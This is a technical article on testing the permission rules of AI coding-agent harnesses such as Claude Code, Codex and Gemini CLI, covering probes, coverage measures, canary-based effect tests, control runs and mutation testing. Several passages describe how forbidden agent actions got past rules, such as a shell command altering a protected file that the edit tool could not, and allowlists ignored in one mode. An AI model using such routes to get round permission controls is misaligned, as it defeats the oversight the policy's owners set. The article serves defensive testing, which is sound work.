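For each rule, the tester then writes at least one call that the harness must deny and one that it must allow, differing as little as possible, for example only in the folder. Without the second call, a harness that refuses everything would pass. With the fault that made every file edit in a session fail, Claude Code would have passed every test in a suite of forbidden edits. A test that passes only if `npm run build` works would have exposed the excessive refusals in version 2.1.259.

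In *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon tested this approach on policies for a library, a hospital, an auction site and a meeting system, with 37 to 130 rules each. Every rule named a role, a permission and a context, such as working days. They generated requests that matched a rule and requests that differed from it in one or more of these elements, then counted how many planted faults each set detected. In all four systems, requests that changed only the role or only the permission detected more faults than the same number of random requests. Changing only the context gave mixed results.

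Those planted faults were changes to the policy's own rules, which probably favours tests derived from the same rules, as the researchers suspected. Their result supports testing close to each rule, but it provides little evidence about faults in routes that no rule mentions.

### Six probes for the example policy

The base set for the example policy has six probes. The last column shows the decision that would result if the rule under test silently had no effect and everything else worked.

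| Probe | Tool call | Expected | Tests | Decision if that rule had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | read `secrets/key.txt` | deny | R1 | allow, through R6 |
| T2 | read `src/app.js` | allow | R6 | ask, by default |
| T3 | edit `deploy/prod.yaml` | deny | R2 | ask, by default |
| T4 | shell `git push origin main` | deny | R3 | ask, through R4 |
| T5 | shell `npm test --ci` | allow | R5 | ask, by default |
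| T6 | edit `src/app.js` | ask | the default | no rule involved |

T2 is the permitted neighbour of T1, and T5 is the permitted shell command to compare with T4. The policy doesn't allow any edits without asking first, so the neighbour of T3 is T6, where the expected result is a question.

These results assume an attended session in a mode that keeps "ask" as the default, such as Claude Code's Manual mode. In auto mode, the edit in T6 correctly goes through without a prompt, so each expected result needs a label giving its mode.

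T2 also proves less in Claude Code than the table suggests. It would pass even if R6 were missing, because Claude Code lets the agent read files in its working folder without asking. T2 is still useful because it would fail if R1 started to match files outside `secrets`.

### Where expected results come from

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, notes that 1,000 test inputs are of little help without a way to determine the correct output for each. Testers call a source of correct outputs an oracle. For a permission policy, the correct outputs have to come from what the rules are meant to allow and forbid.

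If the tester runs every call once on the current version and records the answers as the expected results, any existing mistakes become expected results too. For example, if a Gemini CLI policy wrongly numbers its rules upwards in file order, T1 returns allow. A suite that expects allow will pass until somebody corrects the numbering, and then it will fail.

In *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies*, Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2018) accept recorded responses as expected results only if someone has confirmed that they are correct. Unconfirmed recordings can still show that an update changed a decision, but not which decision was right.

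*A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) explains that finding errors in a configuration requires a separate statement of the security goals to compare it with. People can write these goals as formal properties or test cases, or an algorithm can infer them from existing configurations and access logs. Inference takes the least human effort, but it assumes that most of the existing configuration is correct. That assumption is risky for deny rules, because excess access causes no malfunction that would reveal the error. Shen cites Capital One, which found a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the original misconfiguration.

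Much of the research on testing access policies looks for mistakes in the rules and assumes that the engine evaluating them is correct. Martin, Xie and Yu (2006) state this assumption openly in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*. But when they ran the conformance tests for XACML, a standard language for access policies, on an engine from Sun Microsystems, its decisions differed from the expected ones for 103 of the 337 policies because it did not support some optional features of the language. Someone testing a harness cannot assume that either the rules or the engine is correct, so a failed probe needs further diagnosis to find the cause.

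Somebody has to ask the owner what should happen when an agent edits `secrets/key.txt`, because the example policy's decision is `ask`, while Claude Code denies the edit. The owner may want a denial, since an agent that overwrites a key can break a running service, or may be content with a prompt. The tester should record the owner's answer and reason. If the owner wants a denial and a harness prompts instead, the harness has followed the policy, and the policy needs another rule.

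*Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* describes a way to automate part of this work. The method converts access rules into a logical form and generates two groups of requests from them, one that the system should grant and one that it should refuse. The tester doesn't have to work out each expected result, and any result that differs from the rest of its group indicates an error. Because both groups come from the written rules, the method can detect when the engine departs from those rules, but not whether the rules match what their owner intended.

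### Why ask and deny need separate results

If R2 and R3, two of the policy's three deny rules, stopped working, T3 and T4 would both return ask. Both tests would still pass if they checked only whether the action went ahead without approval.

A prompt still gives a person the chance to refuse, but that person may not review the request closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external interfaces or connected tools.

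Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This habit was more common among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

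These are self-reports from volunteers and do not represent developers in general. Quickly approving a familiar, harmless action can also be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. The survey therefore does not estimate how often someone would approve a push that the policy forbids, but it does show that a prompt is a much less dependable barrier than a refusal. A hasty approval can also cover more than one action, because Claude Code's prompts for file changes can include an option to approve further changes until the session ends.

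A deny from T6 is also worth recording. The harness may be turning every ask into a deny, as in unattended runs, and T3 and T4 are then not evidence that R2 and R3 work.

### What coverage measures count

Coverage is the share of a policy that a set of tests exercises. Martin and colleagues defined three measures of coverage for XACML. In XACML, a system can have several policies, and a rule can have an extra condition, such as a limit on who may use it. In a harness, each settings file corresponds roughly to one policy, and the list of modes in which a Gemini CLI rule applies is a condition.

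| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy coverage | policies that apply to at least one probe ÷ all policies | rules inside a policy that no probe matches |
| Rule coverage | rules that match at least one probe ÷ all rules | rules that match too much, and matching rules that another rule overrides |
| Condition coverage | true and false outcomes reached ÷ (2 × number of conditions) | interactions between rules, and the separate parts of a compound condition |

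T1 to T6 achieve full policy and rule coverage of the example, but R4 counts as covered only because T4 matches it, even though R3 determines the outcome of that call. Xu and colleagues use a stricter definition of rule coverage, which requires a test to reach the rule and make it produce its own decision. By that definition, the six probes cover five of the six rules.

Running `git status` and expecting ask would close the gap in Claude Code, which runs read-only git commands without a prompt unless a rule requires one. If R4 were missing, the command would run without a prompt. In the example's notation, this probe could not detect the loss of R4, because the default is also ask.

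Rule coverage helps find what testers have forgotten. Martin and colleagues found that 11 handwritten requests for a conference-reviewing policy missed 4 of its 15 rules, including the final rule, which denied any request. The example policy uses a default for this instead of a rule, so rule coverage would not count it. That is one reason to include T6.

High coverage is weak evidence that a test suite finds faults. In another experiment, Martin and colleagues generated 200 random requests for each of two policies and 1,000 for a third set, then reduced these suites to 4, 3 and 10 requests with the same coverage. The full suites detected 77%, 94% and 80% of the faults planted in the policies, while the reduced suites detected 69%, 78% and 57%.

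Xu and colleagues found that tests satisfying only rule coverage detected between 50% and 64% of the faults planted in policies with 12 to 1,280 rules. These tests detected none of the faults that made a rule's target or condition always true. For example, if a fault made R1 match every file, the harness would still deny T1, and only a probe outside `secrets`, such as T2, would fail.

Tests that met modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) did much better, detecting about 98% to 100% of the faults. MC/DC requires tests to show that each elementary condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes more tests, and the largest policy needed 3,929 instead of 1,280.

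The same idea is practical for a small rule set. R2 has two elementary conditions: the tool must be edit and the folder must be `deploy`. T3 satisfies both, and T6 changes the folder. Reading `deploy/prod.yaml`, which the policy allows, changes the tool. These three calls are enough to test R2 at this level.

None of these measures can reveal a missing rule. Each is a percentage of what the policy declares, so a route without a rule does not lower it. Testers have to use the list of routes from the first step to find missing rules. A suite's mutation score, the share of planted faults it detects, is a stronger measure than coverage, but it also depends on which faults people think to plant.

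### Choosing combinations

A rule can work in one setting and fail in another. Suppose a team has the six rules, five tool routes (the read, search, edit and shell tools, and an MCP server), four permission modes, three settings sources and two operating systems. The number of combinations is

6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values within each small group of factors, rather than across all factors at once. In pairwise testing, every pair of values from two different factors appears in at least one test. Kuhn and colleagues describe an application that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, where ten tests cover every pair.

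The team needs at least 30 probes to cover every pair of values in its policy, because each probe uses one rule and one route, and there are 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of rule and route. Dividing the policy's 155 pairs of values by the ten that each probe covers gives a lower bound of only 16. Covering every three-way combination of values would take at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 probes.

Some of the 30 pairs are impossible, because a file-reading tool cannot push to a repository. The tester has to exclude them before generating the set. Otherwise the generator may place a useful pair, such as R3 with managed settings, only in a test that cannot run.

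The case for pairwise testing is that most failures depend on few factors. Kuhn and colleagues report that 67% of the failures in a NASA database application were triggered by a single value, 93% by at most two values, and 98% by at most three. But they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs and is not sufficient for critical software. Their data come from medical devices, browsers, servers and the NASA application, and permission checks may behave differently.

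A pairwise test set would have caught one known harness failure, in which Gemini CLI ignored tool allowlists in yolo mode, because it involved only one kind of rule and one mode. In Claude Code, whether a denial holds can depend on the combination of an installed mod, managed settings and the type of login. A pairwise set could include every pair of values from these three factors but omit the combination of three that lets the call through. The operating system also affects which rules apply, because on Windows the agent can run commands through a separate PowerShell tool that has its own rules.

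Pairwise selection also cannot replace deriving tool calls from the rules. When Pretschner and colleagues selected pairs of roles, permissions and contexts without looking at the policy, the tests did no better than random ones in any of the four systems. It makes sense to derive the tool calls from the rules and use pairwise selection for the conditions they run under, such as the mode, the settings source and the operating system.

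Testing every combination is still worthwhile where a single failure would do lasting damage. Nobody can take back a secret once a model's provider has received it, and colleagues may already have copied a pushed commit. For R1, testing all five routes in all four modes takes 20 probes for each combination of settings source and operating system, or 120 in total. A team that keeps R1 only in managed settings and uses only Linux needs only 20. For T2 and T5, where a failure usually means an unwanted prompt, pairwise selection is enough.

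### Permissions written as instructions

Developers write many restrictions as sentences in the agent's instruction file rather than as rules in a settings file. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, studied such instruction files in public GitHub repositories of AI-agent projects created or maintained in 2026, excluding inactive and stub repositories. In 90% of the repositories, they found constraints that depend on the order of actions, such as not committing before running tests. More than 40% contained nested or conditional logic, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official API.

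These percentages are shares of repositories, not of statements, so most individual instructions could still be simple. The paper describes the projects as enforcing these constraints, but written instructions only guide the model unless something else in the harness implements them.

A sentence can become a probe once it identifies an observable action, the circumstances in which the restriction applies, and one correct decision. "Do not commit before running tests" does not yet do this. It leaves open which tests the agent must run, whether they have to pass, and whether a later edit makes the result out of date. Zhang and colleagues give a precise version of a similar rule:

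commit allowed at step *v* ⇒ the agent's record shows "tests passed" before *v*.

This requires the tests to pass but leaves the owner to decide whether the agent must rerun them after an edit.

With those answers, the tester can write a short series of probes. The expected decision is to deny a commit before any test run or after a failed one, and to allow a commit after a successful one. Before each probe, the tester has to put the session into the right state. Pretschner and colleagues had to do the same in their library system, where a test of returning a book first had to borrow one.

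The internet example needs a list of the addresses that count as the official API. It may also need a narrower condition, because a tool call shows the address and the request but not the purpose. An instruction to be careful with production data cannot become a probe until someone specifies which data it covers and which actions it forbids.

Even a precise rule about the order of actions needs a mechanism that records earlier actions, such as a hook that logs test results. The six rules in the example policy cannot express an ordering requirement because they apply to each call separately.

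## Running the tests against the real harness

A tester can run each probe at two levels. A decision test sends the tool call to the policy engine, the part of the harness that evaluates rules, and records the engine's decision. An effect test makes the harness attempt the call and then checks for the effect, such as a new commit in the shared repository. Decision tests don't execute the calls, so a tester can run thousands of them safely and with little compute. Only an effect test covers the whole enforcement chain, from load to apply.

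### Decision tests in Codex

Codex lets the writer of a rule attach test cases to it. In its rule language, R3 could look like this:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git pull origin main"],
)
```

When Codex loads the file, it checks that the pattern matches every command under `match` and none under `not_match`. If someone misspells `push` in the pattern, the first example fails, which exposes the mistake before anyone relies on the rule. OpenAI calls these examples "inline unit tests", after the small automatic tests programmers write for single parts of a program. They test only the pattern, so both examples still hold if someone changes `forbidden` to `allow`. The examples also don't run if Codex never loads the file, so they can't detect that failure.

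The command `codex execpolicy check` tests more of the chain. It takes one or more rule files and a shell command, and lists every matching rule and the strictest decision among them. With R3 and R4 in the file, the push matches both rules and the decision is `forbidden`. Without R3, the decision is `prompt`. An effect test in an unattended session can miss this difference.

According to OpenAI's *codex-execpolicy*, the policy engine's documentation, the output contains no decision if no rule matches. In a live session, the sandbox mode and the approval policy would determine how such a call is handled. The live harness also splits simple scripts into separate commands before it applies the rules, and entering a single command does not test that step.

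| Step in the chain | Inline examples | `execpolicy check` | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | run only if Codex finds the file | skipped, because the tester names the files | covered |
| Parse | covered | covered | covered |
| Merge | skipped | named files only | covered |
| Match | one rule at a time | all rules in the named files | covered |
| Decide | skipped | strictest matching rule, without defaults or modes | covered |
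| Apply | skipped | skipped | covered |

Even the matching step can differ between a decision test and a live session. In early 2026, the Codex policy engine gained a new way to recognise which program a command starts. But the check that Codex runs before executing a command still used the older, narrower matching, as Bolin explained in *core* when repairing it. Until then, the engine could match a rule in a test that the live harness would have missed. Since the repair, the live harness can match a rule that `execpolicy check` misses, because `execpolicy check` uses the new matching only if the tester turns it on.

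A follow-up by bolinfest (2026), in *core*, proposed tests that go through Codex's real tools instead of testing the policy component alone. Each test made a call that a rule should turn into a prompt, refused the prompt, and checked that the tool's output recorded the refusal. The tests were meant to keep later changes from silently dropping the new matching. A bot closed the proposal unmerged on 26 March, after two weeks without updates.

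### An effect test, step by step

An effect test needs a canary, which is a harmless marked file or endpoint that shows whether the forbidden action succeeded. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Set up a clean, disposable environment, such as a new virtual machine with a small sample project and a copy of the policy. It must contain no real credentials, because a failed test carries out the forbidden action. It also needs the same managed settings as the machines it represents.
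2. Start the harness with only the environment variables it needs. These variables can hold secrets, point Claude Code to a different configuration folder, or change which program a command starts. In January 2026, a developer had to repair a policy test in OpenAI's *codex-exec-server* because two ways of starting the shell on a Mac found different copies of git.
3. Record the harness version, the model, the permission mode, the operating system and the settings sources in use, along with a checksum of each policy file.
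4. Plant the canary. For T1, this is a new random string in `secrets/key.txt`. For T3, it is a file in `deploy` with known contents. For T4, a second repository on the test machine takes the place of the shared one.
5. Make the harness attempt the call.
6. Inspect the canary from outside the harness, and ignore the agent's own account of what happened.
7. Discard the session and restore the files, with a new random string for the next run.

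The harness can supply part of the record for step 3. According to Anthropic, unattended runs of Claude Code emit an event at the start that lists the model, tools, MCP servers and plugins. Codex can send a stream of events, called telemetry, to a monitoring system, and *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how this includes the approval policy and sandbox mode at the start of each session.

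Step 6 is simple for edits and pushes because the tester can compare the file or repository with its earlier state. Reading leaves the file unchanged, so the tester has to search for the random string in everything the harness sent to the model. Claude Code can save each request body to a file. It can also put the bodies in its event log, but there it truncates them at 60 KB by default, which may cut off the string.

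A new worktree (an additional working copy) of a developer's git repository is a poor test environment because it can look clean but still be subject to old permissions. When a user approves a shell command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves an allow rule at the root of the repository. That rule applies to every later session in the repository, including sessions in its worktrees.

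A new folder can also lack permissions that the real one has. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after someone accepts a dialog to trust the folder. Unattended runs never show that dialog, so T5 can fail in a new folder even though R5 is correct. Deny and ask rules apply without trust, so the forbidden probes are unaffected. The tester can avoid this by recording the folder as trusted in Claude Code's configuration file before the run.

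For scripts that need the same result on every machine, Anthropic recommends bare mode, which does not search for hooks, plugins, MCP servers or instruction files. It is useful for testing the permission rules by themselves, but it gives the model only the shell, file-reading and file-editing tools, so a tester cannot use it to check whether R1 covers the search tools. The suite also needs runs with the configuration developers use.

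T6 should trigger a permission prompt, so it takes two runs. In one, the tester answers no, and the file must not change. In the other, the tester answers yes, and the file must change as the prompt described.

### A scripted call or a real model

The tool call in step 5 can come from a real model, if the tester asks for the action in a prompt, or from a scripted stand-in. The stand-in is a small program that answers the harness's requests in place of the model and returns a prepared tool call, which the harness handles as if a model had made it.

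The stand-in makes the same call every time, and the tester doesn't have to pay for a model. When a rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code hides that tool from the model. The stand-in can call it anyway, which shows whether the harness would refuse the call. In auto mode, the stand-in must also supply the classifier's answers, or the tester must use the real classifier and accept that its answers may vary.

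Prepared calls can go out of date. If an update renames one of a tool's arguments, the harness rejects the old call as malformed, the canary stays intact, and the test passes for the wrong reason. Markus Eisele describes a similar error in *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (DZone, October 2026). He had written a hook for Bob Shell, IBM's coding agent, to keep edits within a project's source and test folders. The hook looked for the file path where the documentation said it would be, did not find it, and blocked an edit to a permitted file. If he had tried only forbidden files, the hook would have appeared to work.

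Testing with a real model shows which tools and commands the agent chooses. In Eisele's first session, the hook was attached to one editing tool, but the agent made both of its edits with another, so the hook never ran. The edits were the ones Eisele had requested and the project's test passed, so only the list of tool calls revealed the gap. A stand-in for the model that used the tool Eisele had in mind would not have exposed the gap.

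The two methods therefore work well together. The tester can collect tool calls from sessions with a real model and then, for each new version, check that it still accepts their format and replay them through the stand-in.

When a real model makes the attempt, the wording of the prompt affects what gets tested. A general request to update a file tests which tool the model picks and how it reacts to a refusal. A prompt meant to test one rule on one route has to name the exact call. It also helps to say that the file is a test file and that its owner wants the attempt, since the model may otherwise decline.

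### Four possible outcomes

When the expected decision is to deny, each run ends in one of four ways.

| Outcome | Canary | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the rule | intact | the harness received the call and refused it because of the rule under test |
| Blocked by something else | intact | the harness received the call, but a hook, another rule, a person, the sandbox or an error stopped it |
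| Carried out | read or altered | the canary |
| Not attempted | intact | the harness never received the call |

The canary is intact in three of the four cases, but only one of them is evidence that the rule works. A test that checks only for an intact canary will also pass whenever the model declines, misunderstands the request or loses its connection to the provider.

On 14 September 2026, suwa_nobu, a developer who writes on the Japanese site Qiita, reported a test of file protection in Claude Code. The probe altered a protected file in all four runs on one release and in none of the three runs after Anthropic's fix. The developer worked in a throwaway folder, restored the files before each run and judged the result only by their contents. In one control, the prompt asked for a change to the protected file without naming a command, and Claude Code blocked the edit every time. In the other,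 the probe's command successfully wrote to an unprotected file every time.

The first control also shows how a model's caution can hide a rule that isn't enforced. On the older release, the model tried the edit tool, was refused and stopped. It wrote that other tools might succeed but that it would not use them, because somebody had prohibited the change on purpose. The file stayed intact even though the rule did not work on the route the probe used. When the prompt named the exact command, the model ran it every time.

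Logs help distinguish the outcomes. At the end of an unattended run with structured output, Claude Code lists the calls that were attempted and refused. Its telemetry records whether each decision came from the configuration, a hook or a person, and includes a result event for a tool only if the tool ran. Codex also logs each tool decision and whether it came from the configuration or the user.

Even when a decision came from the configuration, any of several rules could have caused it. Claude Code also logs an event when the model's provider marks a response as a refusal, but a model may decline to make a call and explain why without triggering this event. A missing event proves little unless the tester has seen that event in another run on the same version, because an update can break logging too.

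### Control runs

The basic control is to repeat the call with only the rule removed. If the call now succeeds, the rule was blocking it. If it still fails, something else can block it, so the original run does not show whether the rule works.

For T4, removing R3 is not enough, because an unattended harness may still refuse the push through R4. The tester can solve this with a small program that approves and logs every prompt. Claude Code supports such a program and consults it only about calls that its rules, hooks and permission mode have not already approved or denied. If R3 works, the program receives no prompt about the push. If R3 does not work, R4 triggers a prompt, the program approves it, and the commit reaches the test repository.

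A sandbox can hide a dead rule in the same way. Suppose the sandbox prevents shell commands from writing to the test repository. The next table shows the result of one scripted push with R3 and the sandbox switched on and off, while the program approves any prompt from R4.

| R3 | Sandbox | Result if both layers work | Result if R3 is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | blocked | blocked |
| on | off | blocked | carried out |
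| removed | on | blocked | blocked |
| removed | off | carried out | carried out |

Only the second row shows whether R3 works, because R3 is the only layer in that row that could refuse the push. The third row tests the sandbox alone. The last row confirms that the push can succeed at all. Without it, a wrong repository address would look like perfect enforcement. The normal configuration in the first row gives the same result in both columns, so a policy can contain a rule that has no effect for months while every test of the complete system passes.

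This arrangement needs adjusting for some products. Claude Code builds part of the sandbox's configuration from the permission rules, so removing R2 to test the sandbox alone may also remove the sandbox's protection of `deploy`. The tester should enter the path in the sandbox's own settings for that run. R3 does not have this problem because it contains no path.

In Codex, approving R4's prompt also lets the push run outside the sandbox, so the tester has to remove both R3 and R4 to test the sandbox alone. Codex's sandbox mode also depends on where it runs. The cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages, so a tester can learn little from cloud results about the sandbox on a developer's laptop.

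A real model may not attempt a forbidden call because of its own caution rather than the rule. To check, the tester can remove the rule and repeat the request. If the model still doesn't attempt the call, the earlier run didn't test the rule. Scripting the call takes the model's judgement out of the test.

Most of these controls switch off a protection, and the one in the last row of the table switches off both protections, so they belong in the disposable environment from step 1, never on a developer's machine.

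### How many runs are enough

With a real model, the same prompt can lead to different tool calls, so one blocked attempt may be luck. Suppose that each attempt gets past the policy with an unknown probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

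*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 3 attempts without a failure, the bound is 63 percent. After 20 it is 14 percent, and after 59 it is 5 percent. Getting it down to 1 percent takes 299 attempts.

Only runs in which the model attempted the call count towards *n*. If the model made the call in 12 of 20 runs and the harness blocked it each time, the bound is 22 percent, not 14. The bound applies only to the prompt, model, version and settings tested. A different prompt could lead the model to write the command in a form that the rule does not match.

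The three clean runs that suwa_nobu reported after the fix therefore leave the upper bound on the failure rate at 63 percent. The developer says something other than the permission mechanism stopped one of the runs, so only two test the fix, and the bound rises to 78 percent. The comparison between releases is more convincing. If the release made no difference, the probability that all four writes would fall in the four older runs is 1 in 35, or 1 in 15 without the doubtful run. Anthropic's changelog lists the repair, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

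Repeating a test adds little when the tool call is scripted and the engine is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same answer. Each run follows the same path through the code, so 59 identical runs provide about as much evidence as one. The formula does not apply because the runs are not independent samples. The tester learns more by using those runs to test different tool calls, modes and settings sources.

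Some repetition is still worthwhile, because loading a policy can depend on timing even when matching does not. The fault in Claude Code that "sometimes" kept an organisation's rules from applying is a likely example. Each run has to restart the harness to catch such a fault, because all calls within one session use the rules loaded at its start. If a policy fails to load in one start out of ten, three starts have a 27 percent chance of revealing the fault and 22 starts have a 90 percent chance.

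Runs with real models cost money, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tries to reduce the number that a regression test needs. AgentAssay repeats a task, measures how often the agent succeeds, and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85 percent and the agent succeeds in 90 percent of runs, the test is inconclusive after 100 runs but passes after 200.

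The largest reduction in runs comes from a sequential test, a method from the 1940s that checks the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough. It compares two hypotheses: that the success rate is at the required level θ, and that it has dropped by at least δ. Each success adds a negative number, ln((θ − δ)/θ), to a running total, and each failure adds a positive one, ln((1 − θ + δ)/(1 − θ)). The agent passes when the total falls to a lower limit and fails when it rises to an upper one. The limits depend on the error rates the tester accepts.

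Bhardwaj compared the sequential test with a fixed 100 runs per check, using four models on tasks in online shopping, customer support and programming. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average and reduced the mean cost of a check from $0.287 to $0.064. All the experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227 in total.

The agents succeeded in every run of this comparison, so it shows how quickly the method accepts a working agent, not how well it detects a broken one. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation. The paper gives the ordinary pass/fail tests a detection power of zero because there was no drop in the success rate to detect. Another technique, which compares patterns of tool use, length and cost between versions, detected changes in behaviour in 86 percent of cases. Such a change may be harmless, but in a permission test it could be a useful sign that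 the model has stopped attempting the forbidden call.

The reported saving of up to 100 percent comes from analysing recorded runs instead of making new ones. Recorded runs can answer some questions about past behaviour, such as whether an agent broke a given rule during them, but they cannot show whether a new version still enforces a policy. Bhardwaj states that a regression check needs new runs of the new version, although recorded runs of the old version can serve as the baseline.

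The sequential test can also pass an agent that occasionally fails, which is wrong for a deny rule. With a required rate of 99 percent, a smallest drop of 10 points, and Bhardwaj's error rates of 5 and 10 percent, each success subtracts 0.106 from the total, and the agent passes at −2.25, after 22 successes in a row. A failure adds 2.40, but the agent fails only at 2.89. If the harness let one forbidden push through early on, the rule would still pass after 44 blocked pushes. For R3, a single push that reaches the test repository has to fail the test, however many others the harness blocked.

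AgentAssay's method is better suited to measuring how often a model attempts the call, or testing whether a stricter policy makes an agent fail at ordinary work. A few failures are normal in both cases, and the tester wants to know whether the rate has changed.

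## Measuring the test suite by planting faults

A control run removes one rule and repeats one call, to show that the rule blocked it. Mutation testing applies the same idea to a whole test suite. The tester copies the policy, adds one deliberate fault, and reruns every probe against the faulty copy, called a mutant. If at least one probe gives a different result, the suite detects the mutant. If every probe still passes, the suite would also miss the same fault introduced by accident.

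The mutation score is the share of faults that the suite detects:

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ mutants that change at least one decision

The denominator leaves out equivalent mutants, which differ from the original policy in their text but give the same decision for every possible call. No probe can detect them, so counting them would make every suite look worse than it is.

### Kinds of fault to plant

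A mutation operator describes how to introduce one kind of fault wherever it fits in a policy. *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) defines eleven operators for XACML. Eight imitate typos that make a rule or a group of rules apply to every request or to none. The other three imitate logic errors, such as giving a rule the wrong decision or choosing the wrong method of settling conflicts.

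| Fault | Change in XACML | Counterpart in the example policy |
|---|---|---|
| rule never applies | its target or condition is always false | delete R1 |
| rule always applies | its target or condition is always true | make R1 match every file |
| wrong decision | permit becomes deny, or the reverse | turn R4 from ask to allow |
| wrong precedence | another method combines the rules or policies | let allow rules override deny rules |

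These operators switch a whole pattern on or off. Martin and Xie noted that finer operators, which alter single values inside a pattern, were still needed.

Mouelhi, Le Traon and Baudry, a French group, worked on the programs that implement a policy. Their *Mutation Analysis for Security Tests Qualification* (2007) derives mutation operators from the security rules and uses library management software to rank the operators by how hard their faults are to detect. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (Ennahbaoui and El Hajji, 2013) describes operators of this type. Some turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, some replace one role with another, and one adds a new rule. The added rule tests the default, because it decides a request that no rule covered before. *A Generic Metamodel For Security Policies Mutation* (Mouelhi, Fleurey and Baudry, 2008) defines such operators on a general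 model of what policies have in common, so that they can be used in more than one policy language.

Martin and Xie made 906 mutants of eleven policies and tried three sets of requests on each policy. Fifty random requests detected 47% of the mutants on average. A subset of those requests with the same coverage, averaging fewer than four requests, detected 38%. The third set averaged fewer than six requests and detected 59%. A program generated it by flipping each rule's decision in turn and finding a request that revealed the difference. On a conference-reviewing policy, the random requests reached none of the 15 rules and detected none of the 82 mutants, while 15 generated requests detected 79 of them.

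The test sets detected fewer than 11% of the mutants with changed precedence. A request can reveal such a fault only if it matches two rules that disagree, and many policies have few such overlaps. Martin and Xie suspected that many of these mutants were equivalent. They included equivalent mutants in the denominator, so their percentages may be lower than the true mutation scores.

### Ten mutants of the example policy

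The table applies probes T1 to T6 to ten mutants of the example policy, in an attended session where the default is ask.

| Mutant | Fault | Detected by | Change in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | delete R1 | T1 | deny to allow |
| M2 | delete R2 | T3 | deny to ask |
| M3 | delete R3 | T4 | deny to ask |
| M4 | delete R4 | no probe can | none |
| M5 | delete R5 | T5 | allow to ask |
| M6 | delete R6 | T2 | allow to ask |
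| M7 | narrow R1 from `secrets/**` to `secrets/*` | nothing | |
| M8 | make the default allow | T6 | ask to allow |
| M9 | let allow rules override deny rules | T1 | deny to allow |
| M10 | narrow R3 to `git push origin *` | nothing | |

M4 is an equivalent mutant, because without R4 a git command falls to the default, which is also `ask`. The suite detects seven of the other nine mutants, a score of 78%.

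M7 survives because T1 reads a file directly inside `secrets`, where the narrower pattern still applies. M10 survives because T4 pushes to `origin`, the usual name for a project's main shared repository. Two more probes fill these gaps:

| Probe | Tool call | Expected | Decision under the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| T7 | read `secrets/prod/key.txt` | deny | allow, under M7 |
| T8 | shell `git push backup main` | deny | ask, under M10 |

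With T7 and T8 added, the suite detects all nine mutants. M7 and M10 contain faults inside a pattern, a kind of fault that the eleven mutation operators from 2007 don't cover. Without these two mutants, T1 to T6 would have detected all seven of the others, and there would have been no reason to write T7 or T8.

The score also depends on what the tester records. If ask and deny count as the same result, M2 and M3 go undetected, and T1 to T6 detect only M1, M5, M6, M8 and M9, which is five of nine. Adding T7 and T8 raises this to six. M10 still goes undetected because it changes a deny into an ask.

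An unattended run hides the same faults but can produce a higher score. If the harness turns every ask into a deny, M2, M3 and M10 no longer change any outcome, so they become equivalent mutants, like M4. T1 to T6 detect five of the remaining six mutants, or 83%. That is fewer faults than in the attended run, but the score is five points higher. A mutation score therefore needs a label giving the permission mode, as the expected results do.

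Even a score of nine out of nine covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant. Changing the decision of each of the six rules to either of the two alternatives gives twelve more mutants, and T1 to T8 detect ten of them. The two they miss both change R4. If R4 becomes an allow rule, the agent can run any git command except a push without asking, and if it becomes a deny rule, the harness blocks all of those commands. A probe that runs `git status`, with ask as the expected decision, detects both mutants. Since no probe can detect the deletion of R4, a tester who plants only deletions might conclude that R4 needs no probe.

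### Mutants that change nothing

Someone has to decide whether each surviving mutant is equivalent or reveals a gap in the suite. For ordinary programs, no method can decide this in every case. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Permission policies are easier to analyse because they have no loops.

Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020), in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, used a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none. To expose a mutant, a request has to meet three conditions:

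1. It reaches the part of the policy that the mutant changes.
2. The changed part gives a different result from the original part.
3. The difference carries through to the final decision.

For M7, the first condition requires a read call. The second requires a path that matches `secrets/**` but not `secrets/*`, so the file must be in a subfolder of `secrets`. The third holds because R6 allows the read once R1 no longer matches. Reading any such file gives a probe like T7.

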